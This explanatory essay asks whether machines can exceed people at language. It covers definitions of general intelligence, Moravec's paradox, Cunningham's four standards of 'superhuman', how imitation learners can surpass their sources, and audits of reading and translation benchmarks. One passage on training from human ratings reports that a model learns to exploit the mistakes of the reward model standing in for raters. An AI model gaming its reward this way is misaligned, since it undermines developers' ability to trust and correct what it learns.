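# General intelligence and human performance: whether machines can exceed people at language, and what generality then means

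## General intelligence, human level and the things people do best

General intelligence is the capacity to learn and solve problems across a very wide range of domains, including ones that nothing prepared the learner for. The concept is meant to explain the range of things people can do. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but neither can learn to build what the other builds. People have no instinct for either, yet they build both, as well as skyscrapers and space probes. Natural selection cannot have adapted people to build space probes, because none existed while the human brain was evolving.

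Chimpanzees share most of their DNA with people and have brains about a third the size, but no chimpanzee has learned algebra or set a broken bone. Whatever changed in the human lineage seems to have improved learning in many domains at once, rather than adding instincts one by one. Nobody knows quite what the change was, or whether it was one thing or dozens, so the term "general intelligence" labels this ability without explaining it. General intelligence in this sense also differs from the *g* factor that psychologists infer from IQ tests, which describes differences among people rather than between species.

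There is a simple argument that people must learn most of what their brains contain, because the genome is too small to specify it. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, notes that an insect has about a hundred thousand neurons and a genome of a few hundred million bits, which is enough to specify every connection. Insect nervous systems do seem to be hardwired. A human has 100 billion neurons but only a few billion bits of genome, so experience has to determine most of the wiring. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) makes the same calculation for synapses, the junctions between neurons. At one byte each, they hold about 100 terabytes, while the genome holds less than one gigabyte. The argument is convincing evidence that large brains have to learn, but it doesn't explain why humans learn so much more than other primates,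 since a chimpanzee's genome is about as large as a human's.

None of this makes people perfectly general. Children learn to walk far more easily than they learn calculus, though calculus is probably the simpler problem. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) go further and deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. In their view, evolution specialised people for the tasks that mattered to survival, and people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. They report a reply from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible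 problems. That seems right, but it doesn't weaken the comparison with chimpanzees, because humans can learn more widely than any other known animal even if most conceivable problems are beyond them.

### Human level and generality

A general intelligence need not be at human level, although writers often use "general" and "human-level" interchangeably because people are the only clear example of general intelligence. Humans evolved in small steps from earlier primates and kept many older traits, including specialised abilities for running, throwing and outwitting one another. A designed mind could lack all of these. It might learn across as many domains as a person does but perform worse than a person in most of them, which would make it a general intelligence below human level, something not known in nature. Or it might learn across many more domains than people can.

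Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, accordingly treats generality and level as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman and narrow. The first large language models were general, on Musser's account, although they were barely articulate. (A large language model is a neural network that its developers train to predict text, and usually train further on instructions, ratings and checkable tasks.)

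Definitions of general intelligence differ on whether human performance is the standard. A human-matching definition counts a system as general if it does what humans can do about as well as they do it. Hassabis, quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, says the system should manage "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". This definition is appealing partly because it is practical. Researchers can measure human performance, and an employer who wonders whether a machine could take over an engineer's job is asking whether it can do the work about as well as the engineer.

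A broad-competence definition counts a system as general if its competence or learning covers a wide range of tasks, whether or not humans do them well. *Artificial general intelligence*, from the engineers' professional body IEEE, describes a machine whose competence transfers across arbitrary tasks and domains, with no reference to a human standard. The motive for such a definition is that the human level looks like an accident of one species' history. "The human level is an arbitrary point," the AI researcher Ben Goertzel told Musser. It would be odd to deny that an alien that had mastered physics, medicine and architecture was general because it could not read a human face. Universal intelligence, a mathematical measure that covers all computable environments, is about the broadest version of this idea possible.

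Both families of definition exclude narrow systems, which are competent in one domain or a few and cannot learn others unless someone rebuilds or retrains them. The Go program AlphaGo is the usual example. Superintelligence is a higher standard that concerns level as well as breadth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

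The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has carried both ideas from the beginning. Its earliest known use is in a paper about arms races, Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which uses it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve wherever industrial or military work would otherwise need a human intelligence. This description compares machines with people, but the paper adds that such systems need not have any competence irrelevant to the job, and Gubrud expected them to develop through unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

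The phrase caught on only later, and independently of its earlier use. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI. Their provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". They also disliked the rival term "strong AI", partly because it implied that a champion chess machine was "weak". Goertzel concedes that "general" is flawed too, since any real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

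### What people do best

A definition of general intelligence as matching humans needs a list of human abilities. "What people do best" is an ambiguous criterion for that list, because it can mean what people do better than other animals, better than they do other things, or better than machines. No other animal comes close to people at arithmetic, but people are bad at it compared with how well they see or walk, and machines overtook them in the 1950s. Running is nearly the reverse. Many animals are faster than people, but control of the body is one of the human brain's most refined abilities, and engineers struggled for decades to reproduce it.

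Moravec tried to compare human abilities on a common scale by estimating how much computing each would need. Robot vision programs need about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to match the work of a retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS. As a general-purpose calculator, the same brain manages less than a millionth of one MIPS, or under one instruction a second. Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, which suggested to Moravec that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. These numbers are very rough. Moravec extrapolated the estimate for the brain from the retina, which is half a millimetre thick, and the figure of a thirtieth depends on that estimate. Still, the gap between the whole brain's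 work and its arithmetic is a factor of more than a hundred trillion, so it would remain large even if the estimates were far off.

This pattern is called Moravec's paradox. Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, because natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years and on abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000. In a later passage, which *AI: The Great Flood* reprints and dates to 1997, he described human competence as a landscape with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. People are so good at the skills on the peaks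 that they don't notice how difficult those skills are.

Erdil thinks the age of an ability explains only part of the paradox, because the ability must also have made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Erdil also gives a good explanation of why the paradox surprises people. We judge a task's difficulty by how much better the best performers are than ordinary ones, and strong natural selection narrows that gap. Chess looks harder than walking because few people play chess well, while nearly everyone walks well.

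Narayanan (2026) points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would sample tasks, rate each one's difficulty for people and for machines, and plot the two ratings against each other. AI researchers mostly ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. With those left out, the remaining tasks are bound to show an inverse relation. Narayanan also recalls that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012, and people then stopped mentioning it. The paradox is therefore a weak guide to what machines will do next. But keeping the senses of "best" apart requires only a much smaller claim, that tasks do not fall in the same order of difficulty for people and machines. Arithmetic and walking are enough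 to establish that.

Language is the clearest human lead over other animals. It also ranks high among human abilities if the test is that almost every child becomes fluent without lessons. The evolutionary account ranks it somewhat lower because language evolved recently. Erdil places its true difficulty between that of chess and that of muscle control, and thinks this is why fluent chatbots arrived before autonomous robots. For a long time people expected to stay ahead of machines at language, and in 1950 Alan Turing based a test of machine intelligence on that expectation. In the usual version of the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and decides which is the person. The machine passes if judges mistake it for the human often enough. The test measures whether a machine is hard to tell from a person, not whether it is better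 than one, so a machine that multiplied ten-digit numbers instantly would reveal that it was not human.

Social interaction is harder to place. Other primates have a good deal of it, so the human lead over animals is more a matter of degree than it is with language. It is one of Moravec's peaks, and it meets both of Erdil's conditions, since judging other people's motives is an old skill and must have been very valuable to anyone who had it. This suggests that machines would acquire it late, but much of human social life is conducted in words, and a language model can learn that part from text rather than through evolution. Comforting a friend by text message and calming an angry crowd are both social skills, but they may well differ considerably in how difficult they are for a machine.

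### The choices a judge has to make

Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, both said in September 2026 that AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither specified a definition or a test. Anyone checking such a claim has to make several choices first, and it helps to make them in this order because the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

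1. What counts as exceeding people? "Superhuman" means better than humans at a stated task, and the humans might be a random sample of adults, trained professionals or the world champion. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, by many accounts the greatest chess player in history, is not good at chess by the standard of the best programs. Most adults would lose to a mediocre program. The choice of human baseline, the measured human score with which a judge compares the machine's, can settle the verdict before anyone runs the test.

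2. Which tasks count? The same authors sort definitions of AGI by four possible scopes: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything humans can do that is important. A human-matching definition takes one of the two human scopes.

3. Is the judge assessing skill or learning? Some definitions ask what a system can do out of the box, others what it can learn to do. A bright adult who has never seen a Go board fails a test of skill at Go and may do very well on a test of learning it.

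4. How should strengths and gaps combine? Many systems have an uneven profile, "jagged" in the common slang, with some abilities far above human level and others far below. Such a system can look excellent on an average and poor if its weakest ability sets the score.

5. Is any single ability indispensable? A judge may hold that nothing without language could be generally intelligent, whatever else it can do, or may treat language as one ability among many whose absence other strengths can offset. Social skill raises the same question, and the answer need not be the same.

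## What it would mean to be better than people at language

It is easy to check whether a machine exceeds people at arithmetic, because the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In language, the right answer seems to depend almost entirely on what people think. "Dog" refers to dogs only because English speakers use it that way, and a machine that read a sentence differently from everyone else would be misreading it. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, makes the general point that a sentence means something exactly when the average person takes it to mean that. Human judgement is then correct by definition, so no machine can exceed it. A machine that outscores people on a reading test either is just more consistent than they are or has beaten amateurs on a test whose answers came from experts.

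This is probably the best argument that nothing can exceed people at language. It is right about what sentences mean, but skill with language includes much more than that.

### Conventions, command and aims

The speakers of a language together set its conventions, such as what words mean and which word orders are grammatical, and they can change them. "Nice" once meant "foolish", but a machine that still interpreted it that way would be wrong, because speakers now use the word differently. So no person or machine can be more accurate than English speakers as a whole about what English words mean.

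Cunningham allows an exception for grammatical sentences that hardly anyone could interpret without a hint. An example is "Buffalo buffalo Buffalo buffalo buffalo buffalo Buffalo buffalo", which means that bison from the city of Buffalo that are bullied by other Buffalo bison also bully Buffalo bison. A machine that had learned only from ordinary sentences could plausibly find this meaning. Cunningham thinks such cases are too rare to matter much, which is right in practice. Still, they suggest that speakers determine the rules of a language rather than the status of every sentence, and that the rules can have consequences no speaker has worked out.

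A single speaker has much less authority than the community. Anyone can misread a tax form or misuse "disinterested", and it counts as a mistake because other speakers would disagree. So a machine can follow the community's conventions better than any one member does, but not better than the community as a whole. Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, tested this with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. GPT-4 and several hundred people rated English words, for example on how closely "lamb" in "marinated lamb" is related to "lamb" in "friendly lamb". Trott then measured how close their ratings came to averages from earlier published studies. GPT-4 did better than a typical speaker on all four sets of judgements, but averaging the ratings of a very small group was enough to match it, in some cases only two people.

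Results like this explain how a machine can outscore people on a test of understanding even though people define the right answers. If people wrote the answer key, a higher score means only that the machine agreed with the key more often than the people who took the test. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, by Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, describes how such scores led to claims of superhuman ability.

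A machine that never broke a rule of English would have excellent command of the language but might still write dull prose. Persico-Shammas (2026) quotes a remark that grammatical errors are now often a hint that a human wrote the text, and replies that writers break rules on purpose to create a voice or an image.

People usually use language to achieve something, and linguistic conventions don't guarantee success. English speakers decide what a weather forecast or the instructions for a flat-pack wardrobe mean, but not whether the forecast is right or the reader ends up with a wardrobe. Similarly, a translation can inform or confuse a foreign engineer, and a speech can change many minds or none. Who does better at such aims is a matter of fact, and the argument from meaning doesn't rule out a machine doing better than people. One such aim is predicting the next word of a text. *Language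 Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) reports that even small, early models beat people at this.

The rules of chess, like those of language, are human conventions, and a machine that moved its rooks diagonally would not be playing chess. Machines can still be better than people at chess, because the rules define what counts as winning without determining who wins. The rules even determine the outcome of endgames that no player understood until computers analysed them, much as English grammar determines the meaning of the buffalo sentence.

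The argument from meaning therefore limits only how well a machine can say what sentences mean, where the best possible performance is to agree with the community. It does not limit how far a machine can outdo individual speakers in knowing the conventions, or what the machine can achieve by using them.

### Four standards of "superhuman"

"Better than people" is still ambiguous, because there are several ways to turn many people's performance into one number. Cunningham distinguishes four standards. Let $a(q)$ be the correct answer to a question $q$, $\bar a(q)$ the machine's answer and $\hat a_i(q)$ the answer of person $i$ out of $n$. $E$ is the average over all the questions, so the machine's mean squared error is $E[(a-\bar a)^2]$. Each standard requires this error to be no larger than the corresponding human error in the table, where Cunningham's notation is slightly tidied.

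| Standard | Human error to match or beat | Formula | In the example below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average person's | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ | 18 |
| Medium | that of the people's averaged answer | $E[(a-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat a_i)^2]$ | 9 |
| Strong | the best person's | $\min_i E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ | 18 |
| Super-strong | that of the best person on each question | $E[\min_i (a-\hat a_i)^2]$ | 0 |

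Suppose the correct answer to each of two questions is 0. Person A answers 0 and 6, and person B answers 6 and 0. Each person has squared errors of 0 and 36, which average 18, so the average person and the best person both have an error of 18. If A and B average their answers, they get 3 on both questions, and the squared error falls to 9. On each question, one of them is exactly right, so the error of the best person on each question is 0.

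A machine that answers 5 to both questions has an error of 25 and meets none of the standards. A machine that answers 4 to both has an error of 16. It meets the weak and strong standards because it is better than either A or B alone, but it fails the medium standard because A and B would beat it by pooling their answers. A machine that answers 3 to both meets the medium standard as well. Only a machine that gets both questions right meets the super-strong standard, and it still only equals the best that A and B could do between them.

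The standards don't always get harder in the order their names suggest. Cunningham notes that the medium and strong standards have no fixed order. The super-strong standard can also be easier than the medium one, because a crowd whose mistakes cancel out is very hard to beat, however bad its members are individually. If A had answered 6 to both questions and B had answered −6 to both, their averaged answer would have been perfect, while the best person on each question would still have had a squared error of 36.

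Real systems meet some of these standards and fail others. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 555 Americans rate from 0 to 9 how appropriate various behaviours are, such as laughing at a job interview. They asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to predict the average rating for each of 555 scenarios. It came closer to the averages than any participant did, so it met both the weak and the strong standard. Three later models fell just short of the strong standard: Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%.

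None of these models could have met the medium standard, because the average human rating was the correct answer and so had no error. GPT-4.5 almost certainly failed the super-strong standard too. About 40 people rated each scenario, so somebody's rating was nearly always close to the average, while GPT-4.5's prediction was sometimes far from it. For waving to a friend in one's own room, it predicted 3.02, but the average was 7.72.

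The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the participants. They gave their own ratings, whereas the model was asked to guess the average, and a person with unusual opinions may know that they are unusual. Strimling and colleagues reply that when people judge what is appropriate, they are mostly estimating a shared norm. That is plausible for behavior such as fighting in church, but less so for behavior such as chewing gum on a bus.

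GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, met the weak standard but not the medium one in a test of recognising emotions. Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025), in *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, used photographs of people's eyes and asked which of four words described the person's state of mind. GPT-4o got 90% right on average, and the average person 71%. But when they pooled people's answers to each photograph by a vote, the groups of people did significantly better than groups of GPT-4o runs. People make different mistakes, which a vote removes, while one model tends to repeat its own.

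It also formally failed the strong standard, since the best human score was 100%. But that was the best of 17,680 scores on a test with 36 photographs, and someone who is right 90% of the time would get all 36 right by luck about once in 45 attempts. The larger the group, the more the strong standard depends on luck, unless someone retests the best performers.

Pooling answers from different models seems to work better than pooling repeated answers from one model. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, the combined forecasts of twelve language models on 31 yes-or-no questions were statistically indistinguishable from those of a crowd of 925 people. That is roughly a tie on the medium standard, although 31 questions are too few to rule out a sizeable gap in either direction.

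### Whether a system can surpass the people it imitates

A second argument for a human ceiling is about training rather than meaning. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote. A perfect imitator would write exactly as people do, mistakes included, so it seems that this training could at best produce a machine as good as its sources. The people who build such systems often agree. According to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of methods that train machines on expert demonstrations, surpassing the expert is usually not the aim.

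Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version of this. Suppose that $k$ experts supply the training data in equal shares, and that expert $i$ earns an average reward $R(f_i)$ for the quality of the answers. A perfect imitator gives each answer as often as the experts do taken together. Its average reward is therefore just the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the reward of the best expert:

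$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i)$$

The proof is sound, but it applies only if the imitator copies the experts' mistakes as often as they make them and every expert contributes equally on every question. Cunningham lists five ways a system that learns from people can beat them, and the first two work by breaking these assumptions.

**Noise.** A language model gives each possible next word a probability and then picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 1 the model uses the probabilities it has learned, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely word. Suppose many weak chess players face the same position. Each finds the good move 40% of the time, and their blunders vary. A model that imitates them faithfully at temperature 1 also finds the good move 40% of the time. But no single blunder is as common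 as the good move, so near temperature 0 the model almost always plays the good move, as if the players had voted.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with models that learned chess only from records of games on the website Lichess. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, and another only games by players rated up to 1300. Near temperature 0 both played at about 1500, well above any player whose games they had seen. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions where the vote avoided a serious blunder. A third model, which learned from players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is something like a noisy version of a player rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2000. Better players vary less in their moves, and a vote cannot remove the mistakes they share. The experiment is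 convincing evidence that an imitator can meet the strong standard, at least when its sources are weak. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

**Specialisation.** People tend to write about what they know. A model that has learned to predict the typical answer to each question will therefore sound like a hydrologist on water and like an entomologist on insects. It will also sound like an astrologer on astrology, and Cunningham expects imitation to work badly wherever the people who write most know least. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, state the condition precisely for two experts, $a$ and $b$. A model that learns from both can beat both only if

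$$E\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

Here $r_x(f_a)$ is how well expert $a$ does on question $x$, and $g(a\mid x)$ is the probability that a text about $x$ comes from $a$. In words, each expert must tend to write more about the questions they answer better than the other expert does.

Abreu and colleagues then built an artificial world of invented facts, so that no model could have already been trained on them, and simulated experts who each got only 1% or 10% of the facts right. With enough experts, a small language model trained on their writings got nearly all the facts right, and it did better the more the experts kept to their own subjects. In the two-question example above, specialisation means learning A's answer to the first question and B's answer to the second. This matches the best person on every question, but specialisation can't go further because it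 relies on answers that somebody already knew.

**Interpolation.** To get further, a system has to answer questions that none of its sources could, and one way is to combine what different people know. Cunningham's model illustrates this with three unknown numbers, say 10, 3 and 2. Person A learns that they add up to 15, and that the total falls by 6 to 9 if the second number counts as negative, so A can work out that the second number is 3. Person B also learns the total, and that it falls by 4 to 11 if the third number counts as negative, so B can work out that the third number is 2. Neither can work out the total if both numbers count as negative, but a machine that has read both their notes can calculate it as 15 − 6 − 4 = 5.

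In 2023 Cunningham could not name a clear question that a language model could answer and no person could, and offered only likely cases, such as translating between two languages that no one person speaks. Abreu and colleagues have since shown a model answering questions that no single expert could answer in their invented world, where each question required facts from two different experts. The model answered 34% correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing based on simple patterns in the data. When it wrote out the intermediate step first, it got more than 60%. The effect is real but fairly weak in this setting, and much of the improvement came from splitting one hard question into two that some expert could answer. The model was also very small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence of what large models can do.

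**Priors.** Two learners can draw different conclusions from the same data because they start with different assumptions, or priors, and a machine's may suit the problem better. Researchers have known since the 1950s that simple statistical formulas can beat experienced clinicians at making judgements from a few cues. Cunningham imagines a language model that has read centuries of astronomical records and picked up a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. If asked where Venus would be on a certain date, it would use the accepted theory, as an astronomer would. If it had to complete a sentence that began "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it might use the cycle and be more accurate. Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model beating people in this way, so this mechanism had the least support of the five.

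The Venus example also shows that predicting what people write can be harder than writing it. *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* gives the example of web pages that list scrambled codes, called hashes, each followed by the text it came from. The page's author computed each hash from its text, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right gets the hash first, so to predict the text it would have to reverse the scrambling, which is nearly impossible by design. Training on human text therefore keeps rewarding improvement even after a model is as able as the people who wrote it. This doesn't establish whether a real model will get that far.

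Imitation can also leave a machine worse than its sources. In Cunningham's model, this happens when people write down only part of what they know, or when they write a lot about things they don't understand. The four mechanisms described so far allow an imitator to surpass people but don't guarantee that it will.

### Judging prose and writing it

The fifth mechanism is **tacit knowledge**, which people use in making judgements but cannot put into words. It matters most for writing, because nearly everyone can recognise better prose than they can produce. A reader comparing two paragraphs only has to notice which is better, while a writer has to find the better one among an enormous number of possible paragraphs, few of which come to mind. Writers could aim for a good paragraph if they knew exactly what would make it good, but people's explanations of their own taste are incomplete and often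 wrong. In Cunningham's terms, readers judge with their tacit knowledge, while writers who plan a text have to rely on the part of their knowledge they can state.

A machine can get around this by learning to predict which texts people prefer and then searching for texts that score highly. Its predictions capture some of people's tacit knowledge. Developers use this approach when they train a model on people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model isn't copying what people write, so their writing ability no longer limits it. Cunningham cites an early experiment in which people preferred the summaries of a model trained this way to human-written ones 70% of the time. The comparison was not quite fair, because the raters had explicit criteria and the human writers may have been aiming at something else.

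Ratings are limited by the judgement of the raters. Silver and Sutton are leading researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Their *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) argues that a system that learns from human approval can't discover a strategy its raters fail to appreciate. Ratings also create a practical problem, because developers usually train a second model to stand in for the raters, and with enough training the first model learns to exploit the second one's mistakes. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how a Chinese company trained a reasoning model, reports this effect. The company used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final round of training.

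Training on outcomes that a computer can check removes the human limit more thoroughly. DeepSeek's training program had the model write 16 solutions to each mathematics problem with a known answer. It rewarded each solution for a correct final answer and for following a set format, then made solutions that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Nobody had to show the model how to solve the problem or judge its reasoning. On a competition for strong American high-school students, the share of problems the model solved in one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a vote among several attempts, which uses the noise mechanism again, raised the share to 86.7%, far above the average human competitor.

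The model had first been trained on text in the ordinary way, so trial and error improved on what it had learned by imitation. Silver and Sutton describe the same sequence in AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and then generated a hundred million more by itself. They conclude that imitation alone has not reached superhuman ability in many important fields and probably cannot. This is compatible with Cunningham's list, because noise and specialisation help a system match the best of what people already know, whereas Silver and Sutton are mainly concerned with discoveries. Events have supported them on discoveries. AI systems have now proved theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove. These proofs meet even the super-strong standard and are the clear examples that Cunningham could not find in 2023.

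This is harder to apply to language, because nobody can check a paragraph the way a computer checks a sum. The version of DeepSeek's model that learned only from checkable answers was limited at writing. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, the company returned to training on examples of readable writing and on preference ratings. A reward for sticking to one language made the text more readable but the model slightly worse at solving problems.

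Some uses of language, however, have outcomes in the world. Silver and Sutton suggest that a teaching program could learn from its students' exam results, and a recipe writer from whether people enjoyed the cake. The second reward still comes from a person, but it is based on eating the cake rather than on an expert's guess about the recipe. A system could learn in this way to explain things better than any teacher, including by methods that teachers would have rejected. A poem may have no outcome beyond what readers think of it, and their taste remains the standard even if a machine could satisfy it better than any poet.

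Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, writes in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company trains systems by trial and error with no human data. That might well work for mathematics, as it did for Go. It could not be enough for English, because speakers determine what English words mean, and a system can learn those meanings only from them or from what they have written.

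## Measuring machines against people in language and conversation

All four standards of "superhuman" depend on human scores, and for years those scores were unreliable. SuperGLUE, a set of ten English reading tasks from 2019, is a well-documented example. In one task, test-takers answer yes-or-no questions about a passage, and in another they judge whether one sentence follows from a second. When Tedeschi and colleagues audited SuperGLUE in 2023, the best machines beat the human baseline on six of the ten tasks, in one case by almost eight points, but the people and the machines had been tested very differently.

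The machines answered every question, while on most tasks the people answered only 100. On the yes-or-no task, that was 3% of the test. The people scored 89.0% there and the best machine 92.4%, but a score from 100 questions has a standard error of about three points, so a gap of that size could easily be luck. The scoring rules differed too. On most tasks the organisers took a majority vote among several people, which holds machines to something like the medium standard. On a task about word meanings they averaged the individual scores, which is the weak standard. (The machines failed that one anyway.)

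The people often had little reason to try hard. On one task they earned an average of $3.60 an hour. On another, for which the pay is unpublished, they got 18% of simple true-or-false judgements wrong.

Some of the answer keys were wrong. One passage explains that shower gel works well as shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the keyed answer is yes. In another item, "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" is marked wrong. A machine trained on thousands of items from the same source can learn such quirks, whereas a careful reader loses a mark. Some programs did surprisingly well at judging whether one sentence follows from another without seeing that other sentence. The people who wrote the items had tended to use words like "not" when they needed a contradiction, and the programs had learned this pattern.

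Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence that the machines were superhuman, and none that people were still better. Their recommendations suggest four checks for any later comparison:

1. People and machines should answer the same items, and enough of them to rule out luck. The machine should not have trained on them.
2. The people should be skilled at the task and have a good reason to do it well.
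3. The researchers should state how much time everyone had and what tools they could use.
4. Somebody should have checked the answer key. Where no key is possible, as with a short story, the judges should not know which text came from a machine.

It also helps if the researchers publish each person's answers, since nobody can work out the best person's score from an average.

### Predicting words and analysing sentences

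Next-word prediction passes the fourth check easily, because the correct answer is the word that actually comes next in the text. Machines have been better than people at it for years, and *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) examines why. People read predictable words faster, so researchers in the psychology of reading use language models to estimate how predictable each word is. In studies before about 2022, the models that predicted text best also matched human reading times best. Among the more powerful models since then, better predictors fit reading times worse, because they too easily predict words that slow human readers down.

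Oh and Linzen attribute this to models' better long-term and short-term memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta trained its model Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Models also forget much less of what they have read, so a model is likely to complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", which many readers couldn't do. In the short term, a model keeps every earlier word of a text available, often over tens of thousands of words, so it can predict a repeated passage almost perfectly. People reading a passage for the second time predict it much less accurately.

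Models' predictions become more human-like when researchers train them on less text or limit their access to earlier words. That supports the explanation, although Oh and Linzen call some of the evidence on long-term memory preliminary.

This result is superhuman by the weak standard, since the comparison is with ordinary readers, and most of the advantage lies in memory and knowledge. Those aren't sharply separate from language, though. A model has probably stored more idioms, from more dialects, than any reader has, and idioms are part of a language. English grammar also permits the sentence "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", but readers often lose track of which animal ate the malt because several candidates compete in memory. Models seem to have much less trouble, and it isn't obvious whether to call that better grammar or better memory.

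Better predictors can still become more like people in some respects. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared models' predictions with people's guesses on 3,085 sentence openings, for each of which at least 100 people had typed the next word. Within one family of fairly small models, the larger ones matched people's guesses better. But when three-quarters of people had chosen the same word, even the best-matching model gave it a probability of only about a quarter. Reading and deliberate guessing evidently draw on somewhat different things, so a claim that a model is "human-like" should specify the task, just as a claim that it is "superhuman" should.

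Explaining how a sentence works is a different skill from predicting it, and a model can't do it from memory if the sentence is new. Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023), in *Large linguistic models*, gave language models 120 newly written problems like those linguistics students solve. One was to draw the two structures of "Eliza wanted her cast out", which can mean that Eliza wanted a plaster cast off or wanted someone expelled. Another was to find the sound rule in 40 words of an invented language. Three graduate students in linguistics marked the answers.

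In a 2025 revision of the study, OpenAI's model o1 did far better than three older models. It drew correct structures for 63% of the ambiguous sentences, 87% of the sentences that nest one phrase inside another of the same type, and 93% of those in which a word has moved, like "when" in "When do you think she will arrive?" It worked out where the sound rule applied in 63% of the invented languages, while the other models all scored below 14%. It could also add a third nested clause to a sentence that most people would already find hard, "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented".

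Quanta Magazine's *In a First, AI Models Analyze Language As Well As a Human* reported this in October 2025, but the study did not measure the parity claimed in the title, because no people took the test. All 3,600 of its data points are grades of models' answers, and none of the four standards can be applied without a human score. The experiment is good evidence that a model from 2024 could do real grammatical analysis. This is a skill with language itself, since stored facts are of little help with invented languages. No one knows what a professional linguist would have scored on the same items, though 100% seems a closer guess than 63%. The article added that no model had yet taught linguists anything new about language.

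### Translation

In translation, machines can be compared with professionals. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs a contest in which experts mark the errors in both machine and human translations and grade how serious each error is. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, reviewed three years of results. A human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year, the human translation came second of 15 entries from Japanese into Chinese and eighth of 15 from English into Spanish. From English into German, the two human translations came sixth and ninth of 19. The experts found at least one error in 19% to 42% of the human segments in 2024.

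These results meet the weak standard for the translators concerned, but with only one or two translators per language pair, we can infer little about the best ones. Picking out the top machine after the scoring also favours the machines, although that can't explain a human translation coming eighth. In the same year's contest, a quicker scoring method put the human translations in the top group in 7 of 11 language pairs. So machines and hired professionals were probably about level in 2024 on ordinary texts in well-documented languages. The comparison will be difficult to repeat because tests are losing their human baseline. According to WMT (2026), any reference translations for this year's test are machine output that people have corrected or a program has selected and reviewed.

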